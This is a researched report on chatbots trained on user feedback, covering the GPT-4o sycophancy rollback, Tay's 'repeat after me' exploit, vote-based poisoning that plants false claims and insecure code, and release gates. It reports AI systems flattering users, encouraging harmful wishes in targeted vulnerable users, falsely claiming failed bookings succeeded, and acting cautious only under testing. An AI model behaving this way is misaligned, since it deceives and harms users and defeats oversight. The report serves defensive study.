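The model whose training signal increased conversation length the most was the worst of the three at retaining users, so a company that judged the models by conversation length alone would have chosen it. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

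Chai's star ratings were less useful. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length. One trained to predict ratings of three stars or more increased the length by about 10%, which suggests that the useful information was in the few low ratings.

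Training on Meta's reward led an assistant to end conversations, while Chai used its continuation reward to select replies that prolonged them. Both companies measured users' approval, but neither study measured whether the conversations benefited users. Engagement remains a training target for social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds in which developers release a model, gather data from its conversations, train reward models to estimate what raises engagement, and use them to update the chatbot.

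### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

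The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.7. If the total is the main reward plus $w$ times the rating, the flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.25. If three changes each add 0.1 to the effective weight of users' approval, any one or two of them would pass a test, but all three together would make flattery the better strategy.

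OpenAI's tests before release gave mixed results. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they described the problem more as one of tone and style than as sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

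These facts about the process are well established, since OpenAI was describing its own decisions and had little reason to invent embarrassing ones. It was less certain about the cause. It said it believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports the obvious experiment of training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two.

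Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that teams investigating the update found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its account is firmer than OpenAI's public one but includes no data.

Their article also reports that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was sycophantic too. CEO Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. But OpenAI's first post suggests that the company already used thumbs ratings in some form, so it isn't clear from the public record how much the ratings contributed.

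### How returning users influenced the choice

By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidate versions of a ChatGPT update, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

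Users' approval was therefore used twice, first as a reward during training and then as a reason for choosing one trained version over another. Removing the thumbs reward would have ended only the first use. In simulations, the same outer loop favored recommenders that shifted their users' interests.

OpenAI made its first fix about three days after the rollout began. In that time, a product updated every five hours, like Cursor's, would have gone through about fourteen versions. If each version had been trained on thumbs ratings of the previous one, users who liked the flattery would have been reinforcing it while staff were still reading the complaints.

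After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on trials by staff, add sycophancy tests to its release checks, and consider an extra trial stage for users who volunteer. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These rules address the failure in April, when OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because the numbers were favourable.

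OpenAI still had a commercial incentive to seek users' approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told employees in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". It also reports that training on users' one-click feedback had significantly raised daily use, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects.

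OpenAI also responded by giving users some control. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people choose a style and adjust the warmth. Users can ask for a friendly tone through a setting, so the developer doesn't have to infer that preference from ratings that also reward agreement.

### Is coming back a sign of benefit?

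*SAGE* (2026) argues for using retention as a target. It describes Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, whose developers repeatedly rewrite the system prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and test the new versions on live users. The main measure is whether people return the next day. The developers chose retention because the app logs it automatically, whereas many users skip or abandon clinical questionnaires. They also point out that people who used Ash more showed greater improvement on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and that an app can't help people who have stopped using it.

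However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research on ChatGPT in which the people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed surveys of more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily for a month.

Both findings may be right, since a product built for therapy differs from a general assistant. But neither shows that use caused the outcome. Lonely people may turn to ChatGPT more, and people whose depression is lifting may have more energy to keep using Ash. The link between use and improvement could also disappear once developers select prompts for retention, because a prompt can bring people back by helping them or by making them dependent. Giving the questionnaire to a random sample of users in each A/B test would help tell whether a prompt benefits users or makes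 them dependent, but it would require the slow data collection that Ash's developers wanted to avoid.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated vulnerable users with language models, because researchers can't ethically let a chatbot learn by trial and error which real people reward bad advice. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these labels and repeated the process with the new version. This is closer to live learning than Meta's or OpenAI's training, because each round used reactions to the latest version.

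The main experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through safety training. The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could win approval.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encouraging it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claiming that the booking had worked, or talking the user out of the trip |
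| Advice on a first harmful step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking it | Leaving out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had behaved well in almost every case. Larger models, including one with 27 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified them from details in the conversation, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. The results were similar when the descriptions of these users didn't mention gullibility.

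Suppose approval earns a reward of +1 and disapproval −1, the 2% approve only of encouragement, and everyone else approves only of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Giving each group the kind of reply it approves of earns 1. Compared with honest advice for everyone, this raises the share of approved replies from 98% to 100%, which would count as an improvement in an A/B test.

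The chatbot can target these users without recognising them perfectly. Suppose 90% of them show some sign, and so do 1% of other users. Then 65% of the people with the sign belong to the vulnerable group, so encouraging everyone who shows it raises the average reward. If 5% of other users showed the sign, the figure would drop to 27%, and encouraging everyone with the sign would no longer raise the average reward. Targeting therefore depends on how much a conversation reveals about the user, and a product that remembers past chats has more of this information. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

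The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they concede that the setup for advice on harmful first steps is unrealistic. On Meta's test prompts, the heart-trained versions committed only slightly more safety violations than the baseline. But Meta also trained them on a safety reward, and a set of test prompts could easily miss behaviour aimed at a few people. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users can be many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users per version would include about 70 such users in each group.

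### Balancing approval against other rewards

The most common remedy is to train on other rewards as well. In Meta's results, this limited the damage but didn't remove it, since helpfulness fell even with the largest weight on helpfulness. This is probably because each reward had its own set of prompts. When the model answered a prompt from the heart set, only the heart reward scored the reply, so an unhelpful goodbye wasn't penalized. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell to someone who has just asked a question would then get no heart reward, while a farewell at the natural end of a chat still could. They didn't test this rule, but instead tried several weights and found the lower one acceptable.

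Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets into the training data for their simulations, but this did little. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations persisted even when the safety datasets made up 75% of the data. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which the filter could detect, and learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

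### Waiting before asking for a rating

A rating is more informative once the person has seen how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tested this in a simulated marketplace where a chatbot helps customers choose products. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but sharply reduced the customers' real benefit. For instance, the chatbot learned to tell customers who wanted 8K resolution that a product had it when it didn't. When raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, training increased the real benefit, and the chatbot admitted when a product lacked the feature. This is good evidence that seeing the outcome makes ratings better for training, but a simulation can show the outcome at once, whereas a real customer may take weeks to discover it.

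OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it doesn't explain how in its posts. Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply. Waiting for later ratings also conflicts with fast updating, as it does for code edits. If a model is updated every five hours, a rating given after a week applies to a version about 34 updates old. A developer could train a reward model on delayed ratings and use its predictions in the faster loop, but would need to check those predictions regularly against new ratings as the assistant's behaviour changed.

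### Testing for sycophancy directly

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but it could have had one, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. One kind of sycophancy test challenges a model's correct answer and counts how often the model abandons it. Another gives the model a user's biography and opinions and checks whether its answer matches them.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of test to measure sycophancy in saved checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. After a model had been trained to imitate example answers, its sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

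This corrects the idea that people's ratings are the main source of flattery, and it means that dropping a thumbs reward won't produce a frank model. But it doesn't rule out that live ratings add to flattery, because the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights and learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from their own users' reactions. Some scores also had little room to rise because they were close to the maximum before preference training. One model had already reached 91.8% on the test of agreement with users' opinions.

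Later ChatGPT models are still sycophantic to some degree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured whether chatbots gave people more arguments for the choice they already favoured than against it, and rated how much the chatbots agreed with and flattered them. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, taken together, were sycophantic on average across 30 tasks. The agreement and flattery ratings showed no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

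General tests can also miss manipulative behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on their manipulative chatbots, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the chatbot's scores were the same as before training. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the harmful replies continued. Developers are more likely to find such behaviour if they test the model on conversations like those used in training, and if they compare its replies to pairs of users who ask the same question but differ in how dependent or easily led they seem. Williams and colleagues' trained chatbot gave different advice to the two users in such a pair.

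## Tay and the problem of hostile users

The GPT-4o update went wrong without any attackers, but some users deliberately try to make a product misbehave. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew within a day. Many of Tay's worst messages came from a command that made it repeat whatever a user typed. Tay is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can't safely learn from the public, though people often cite it as proof.

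### Tay's day online

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. The company wanted to study how people talk to a machine, and hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. NPR (2016) quotes the project's website: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote in the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot before its release.

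The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and forum posts. A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on 4chan's /pol/ board, whose members enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they goaded the bot more or less at random, with little result beyond some laughs. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan. Tay signed off just after midnight. By then it had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge (2016).

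Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first told reporters that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", then blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25 Lee apologised, took responsibility and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", without describing the vulnerability. He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the chatbot posted about drugs before the company withdrew it again.

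### Repeating, reusing and learning

Accounts of Tay tend to merge three mechanisms, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Mechanism | How a troll's words would reach other people | Evidence that Tay worked this way |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating on command | Tay posts the words once and people share the post | Tweets, forum posts and press reports |
| Reusing stored conversations | Tay keeps the words and uses them in replies to others | Inference from Tay's output and Microsoft's publicity |
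| Reinforcement learning | Users' reactions become rewards that change the weights | None published |

Repeating on command involves no learning, since a few lines of ordinary code can do it. Exploring Possibility Space suggests that "repeat after me" may have been a developers' tool that Microsoft forgot to remove, which would make the disaster a failure of routine software testing.

Several writers believed that Tay also reused what users wrote to it. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the bot first repeated racist comments and then worked the language into its own tweets. The blog Ftrain said that Tay stored users' phrases and rearranged them. Exploring Possibility Space made a similar claim but retracted it after a search turned up no case of Tay reusing a troll's text. It did find an offensive reply that nobody had dictated, in which Tay linked the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler.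 That reply could equally have come from trolls' conversations or from badly filtered text that Microsoft used before launch.

Microsoft wouldn't tell NPR how the algorithm worked, and its public statements mention neither a reward nor any change to a model's weights while Tay was online. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be ruled out, but there is no reason to assume it. Later summaries often leave out this uncertainty. For example, PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes users skewing Tay's dataset with the documented "repeat after me" command, although there is no documentation that the command had this effect.

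Tay shows how easily a small organised group can dominate an open channel. The members of one forum only had to send more messages and share the trick that worked, so they didn't need to outnumber Tay's other users. The risk was also foreseeable. In the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), the computer scientist Kris Hammond said, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming."

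Tay is much poorer evidence about learning from rewards, because its users could supply the words it posted. Microsoft's MSN homepage was learning from readers' clicks that same year, and a troll with a thousand accounts could only have pushed one editor-approved story above another.

### BlenderBot 3: collect first, train later

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights and access to web search, to American adults in August 2022. Visitors had to agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the technical report, describes an agent that "continually learns" in its title, but explains in a footnote that training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online". In the terms used here, this is batch feedback training.

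Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 made offensive remarks. Fortune (2022) reports that Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, called them painful but defended public demos as necessary for building robust systems. Visitors hadn't trained the bot to make these remarks, because its weights hadn't changed since launch. If Meta had been updating it live, many people would probably have blamed trolls, as they did with Tay. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports early figures showing that users flagged 0.11% of 260,000 rated messages as inappropriate.

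In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flagged ones were usually enough. By this test, 26% of 227,637 conversations were adversarial. The researchers concede that the cutoff is fairly arbitrary.

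They then paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages, with three people voting on each.

| What the user had done | Messages that crowdworkers called good |
|---|---|
| Liked the message | 89.7% |
| Given no feedback | 82.5% |
| Flagged it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Flagged it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Flagged it as off topic | 38.4% |

A like is weak evidence of a message's quality, since the crowdworkers approved of most unrated messages too. Complaints were more informative, but the crowdworkers disagreed with nearly half of those about inappropriate replies. Some of these disputed complaints were presumably mischief or mistakes, but in other cases the user may have noticed something hurtful that three crowdworkers missed.

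People who were hostile to the bot often still rated its messages honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 35.6% of the messages that users had flagged as off topic in adversarial conversations, slightly less than the 38.8% in ordinary conversations. Discarding all feedback from people who insult the bot would therefore waste useful data.

Meta's reward model, trained on 94,428 reactions from users, agreed with crowdworkers' verdicts 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose feedback looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead reached 88.8%. The test favours the crowdworkers' labels, because it also used crowdworkers' verdicts as the correct answers, but the results suggest that paying for some careful labels helps more than filtering many free ones.

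The researchers also tried training a small version of the bot to imitate what users had typed, which is roughly what people think Tay did. The share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. When they instead used the reward model to label the bot's past replies, and trained the bot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones, the share rose to 90.4%. In a separate test, human judges rated 94.4% of responses from the final model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. A chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, at least when the developer has months to work on the data and pays people to check it.

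### Telling helpers from trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for removing unreliable users in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took messages that crowdworkers had correctly labelled safe or unsafe, divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each, and made half the users trolls. They then trained a classifier on the resulting 200 or so labels and tested it on clean data.

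The filters start by splitting the data into parts. For each part, a model trained on the other parts predicts the labels, and the filter compares its predictions with the labels users gave. One filter removes each label that differs from the prediction. Another removes everything from a user whose labels differ too often. A third removes everything from the users whose labels differ most often and, for everyone else, only the labels that differ.

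The table shows the classifier's error rate. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only abusive messages that were hard to recognise as abuse, and labelled all of them safe.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removes labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removes users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removes users and labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
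| Perfect knowledge of the trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helps, because trolls tend to reoffend. But removing everything from suspicious users discards too much, since even these trolls were right a fifth of the time. The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls, although only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. When there were no trolls, it slightly increased the error rate by removing honest data.

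All three filters made things worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. A filter that relies on other users to identify dishonest ones has little evidence to use when only dishonest users discuss a subject.

These experiments are small, and trolls rarely make up half of a product's users. The experiments also cover only one round of training. Ju and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow or correct themselves if a model kept learning from its users, which is the question that matters most for online learning.

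### How votes can plant a falsehood

Feedback poisoning means giving feedback to change what a model does for other people. Tricking a chatbot into saying something vile in one's own conversation is different, because the next user still gets the normal model. A thumbs-up might seem too crude to plant a particular claim, since the voter can't write the text the model trains on.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hostile user can plant a false claim in a model using only ordinary prompts and votes. The researchers trained open models of about 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned ratings. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model treat a made-up animal called a wag as real. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, the model chose the false claim in a two-option question between 51% and 65% of the time, depending on the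 version of the attack, up from 5%. The questions didn't contain the attacker's prompts, so the change would have affected all users.

Adding honest ratings gave limited protection. The researchers tried to plant false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the stock market.

| Ordinary ratings | False headline chosen, no poisoned ratings | False headline chosen, 1,000 poisoned ratings |
|---|---|---|
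| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as honest users' varied mistakes largely do. Most honest ratings are also about other subjects, so they don't correct a false claim about the stock market. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so running such a test before release wouldn't catch the problem.

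The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, it still gave its usual answers about the wag and the news. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hilel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, coding assistants are more vulnerable to this attack than the wag example implies.

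The effect also depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from answers rated individually as good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports effects of 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open answers. The paper describes these effects as comparable to the KTO result, but they are far smaller.

Hilel and colleagues did not test a commercial system, and a live loop could behave differently. They made one pass through the data, so extra honest ratings probably added training steps without reducing the effect of each poisoned rating. Cursor, by contrast, averages a very large batch into each update, so a few hundred bad votes among millions would barely change the average unless they concerned code that few other people write.

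### Capping each account

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Suppose 10,000 accounts rate a chat assistant's replies, and attackers use 100 of them (1%) to supply 30% of the ratings. The developer then counts at most ten ratings from each account.

| Group | Accounts | Ratings per account | Total | Total after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
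| Honest enthusiasts | 500 | 46 | 23,000 | 5,000 |
| Other honest users | 9,400 | 5 | 47,000 | 47,000 |

Suppose 40% of honest ratings for a certain kind of reply are approvals, while attackers always approve. Before the cap, attackers supply 30% of the ratings, so the overall approval rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 100% = 58%. With +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, the average reward is +0.16, so training makes the reply more common even though most honest ratings are disapprovals. After the cap, attackers supply 1.9% of the ratings, the approval rate falls to 41%, and the average reward is −0.18, close to the −0.20 that honest ratings alone would give.

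The cap also discards 18,000 honest ratings, about a quarter of the total, all from the people who use the product most. Attackers can get around it by opening more accounts. They would need about 2,230 accounts to regain their 30% share, which would be expensive if each account required a paid subscription but not if it required only an email address.

An overall cap does little to protect rare subjects. If 1% of the remaining honest ratings concern a particular company, that is 520 ratings. The attackers can use all 1,000 of theirs on that company and supply two-thirds of the ratings about it. Limiting each account to one rating per subject would cut their share to 16% if every honest rating came from a different person, but the developer would have to decide what counts as one subject.

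### When honest users look like attackers

Trust scores, like those Ju and colleagues tested, give more weight to users whose past feedback looks reliable, which usually means it agrees with other people's. Suppose 3% of programmers use an old version of a library, in which a popular suggestion crashes. They reject it every time, but a model trained on everyone's reactions predicts that they will accept it. If most of their work uses that library, the filter will treat them as trolls. The next model will then train without their rejections, and its predictions will match their feedback even less.

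Anomaly detection looks for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of new accounts rating the same subject within an hour. It can catch attackers whose individual votes look normal, but honest users produce the same patterns when an update breaks something or a chatbot insults a religion. When attackers are rare, even an accurate detector removes many honest users. If it catches 90% of the 100 attackers above and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest users, it removes 90 attackers and 198 honest users. The model would lose little if those 198 were spread evenly, but if they all belonged to a community of 500 people who use a word differently from everyone else, that community would lose about 40% of its influence.

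A developer can limit this harm by giving suspicious feedback less weight instead of deleting it, and by paying reviewers to check a sample. The reviewers need relevant knowledge, because a majority vote of three crowdworkers is likely to repeat the majority's mistake about the old library or the unfamiliar word.

### Buying time and undoing damage

Holding feedback for a day before training on it gives staff time to notice an attack. Tay's trolls took five minutes to share their trick, so a system that trains on feedback within the hour would often learn from an attack before staff had read the forum. But the delay also makes the data older. Cursor's Tab model, for example, would train on reactions to a version 12 to 16 updates old.

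Delay also doesn't help against an attack that nobody notices, so developers keep old checkpoints. They can restore one quickly, but it can be hard to decide which. If poisoning began on Monday and staff discover it on Friday, a product updated every five hours has gone through about 19 versions. Returning to Monday's version discards four days of learning from honest users. The developer must also remove the poisoned feedback from storage and from any reward model trained on it, or the next update will bring the problem back.

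Restoring a model's old weights doesn't withdraw what it has already told people or the code they have accepted from it. Microsoft spent hours deleting Tay's tweets, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, but users had already saved screenshots.

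## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

Restoring an old checkpoint helps only if the developer has good reason to think it was safe, usually because it passed tests before release. Test results apply to one set of weights and the filters and instructions used with them. The results cover six months of use if a product keeps those weights for six months, but only about five hours on Composer's schedule. After that, the developer needs an argument that the next version behaves like the last one.

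Test results go out of date even when a model's weights are fixed, and live learning changes the weights as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may later get more out of the same weights.

### Three ways an evaluation could expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes three scenarios for CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some of the scenarios are more plausible than others.

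In one scenario, CodeBot gradually gets better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. This could easily happen if the training imitates what users write. It is less likely if the model learns only from which suggestions users accept or reject, because those rewards mostly make the model more likely to produce things it could already produce. That can still matter, for instance if the model goes from writing a working exploit in one attempt in a thousand to one in ten.

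In another, CodeBot learns to give in when users argue with a refusal by saying, often truthfully, that they need the code for authorised security testing. Suppose 95% of the people who argue have a good reason, and everyone who argues approves when the model gives in. Giving in then earns +1 every time. If the developer counts a harmful answer to the other 5% as −20, giving in is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 on average, slightly worse than doing nothing. But users' ratings never include that −20. Meta's heart reactions had a similar bias against refusals.

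In the last scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and is more cautious with testers than with ordinary users. The same difference could arise even if the model doesn't recognise those questions. Live training changes how the model behaves in conversations with users. If few of those conversations resemble a safety test, the model may remain cautious in tests after it has stopped being cautious with users.

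### What harmless training does to refusals

Researchers have measured the second kind of change in ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on example answers. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained eight open chat models on five sets of harmless examples, producing 138 new versions. Of these, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original models did, which the researchers counted as weakened refusal.

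The table covers the seven models in the main experiment, each trained three times on 1,600 examples from each dataset.

| Harmless training data | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
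| Maths problems and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 | Mostly within a few points |

In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 examples, out of an eventual rise of 22. The damage was also hard to predict, because repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points. Training on maths problems may also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after training on the same maths dataset, including a Llama model whose refusals held up in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

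A live product goes through many rounds of training, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the safety losses compound. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three tasks in sequence, which were coding, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, and in each one both of their main models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before. Much of the difference between orders appeared after the last task. Three rounds are too few to show whether the losses would keep growing over hundreds of updates or level off.

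Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried mixing 500 safety examples into each round of 5,000 task examples. The training then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{examples}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{original}}$$

where $L_{\text{examples}}$ is the model's error in reproducing the right answer to each safety example, and $L_{\text{original}}$ is the distance between its outputs on those examples and the original model's. With only the $\beta$ term added, a Mistral model complied with harmful requests 51 points less often than the original. But it also refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous 53 points more often. With only the $\alpha$ term, both figures stayed within about 5 points of the original. A developer who wants the tested behaviour to persist can therefore train for that directly, although the model then keeps the original's faults as well.

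These experiments show that a developer can't assume safety behaviour survives further training just because the new data is harmless. However, they used supervised training on small and medium-sized models, while Cursor's loop uses reinforcement learning on a much larger one. Cursor has published no measurements of how that model's refusals change.

### How small losses get past a release gate

A five-hour cycle allows four or five releases a day. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful test requests, and the release gate lets each version score up to 0.1 percentage points lower than the one before. If every version scores the full 0.1 points lower, they all pass even though the refusal rate keeps falling.

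| Releases | Time | Refusal rate | Change from previous version | Change from first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 97.9% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 2 days | 97.0% | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 4 days | 96.0% | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 88.0% | −0.1 | −10.0 |

After three weeks the model complies with six times as many harmful requests as at the start. In practice a gate would have to allow drops bigger than 0.1 points, because detecting a change that small 80% of the time would take about 315,000 test requests for each version.

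The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the last checkpoint that experts examined thoroughly. If the gate allows a total loss of 1 point, the model above reaches that limit in two days. By the twentieth release it has lost 2 points, and a test with 5,000 requests will almost certainly block it. Cursor hasn't said which earlier version it compares new Composer checkpoints with on CursorBench.

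Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. If each of a week's 34 candidates is slightly too weak but has a 7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 90%. If the test compares each version with its predecessor, the weak version that passed becomes the new standard, and the next test is less strict. Comparing every version with a fixed reference keeps the test equally strict.

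The gate needs separate limits for different behaviours. With ten equally weighted categories, a 10-point loss in one lowers the average by only 1 point, and gains in the others can cancel out that drop completely. The developer must also replace the reference occasionally, for example when the product gets new tools, and fully assess each new one.

An automated gate can use real conversations as well as written tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes the old model's answers from past conversations, has a candidate model write new ones, and counts how often the new answers are bad. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tested this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking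 at data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time.

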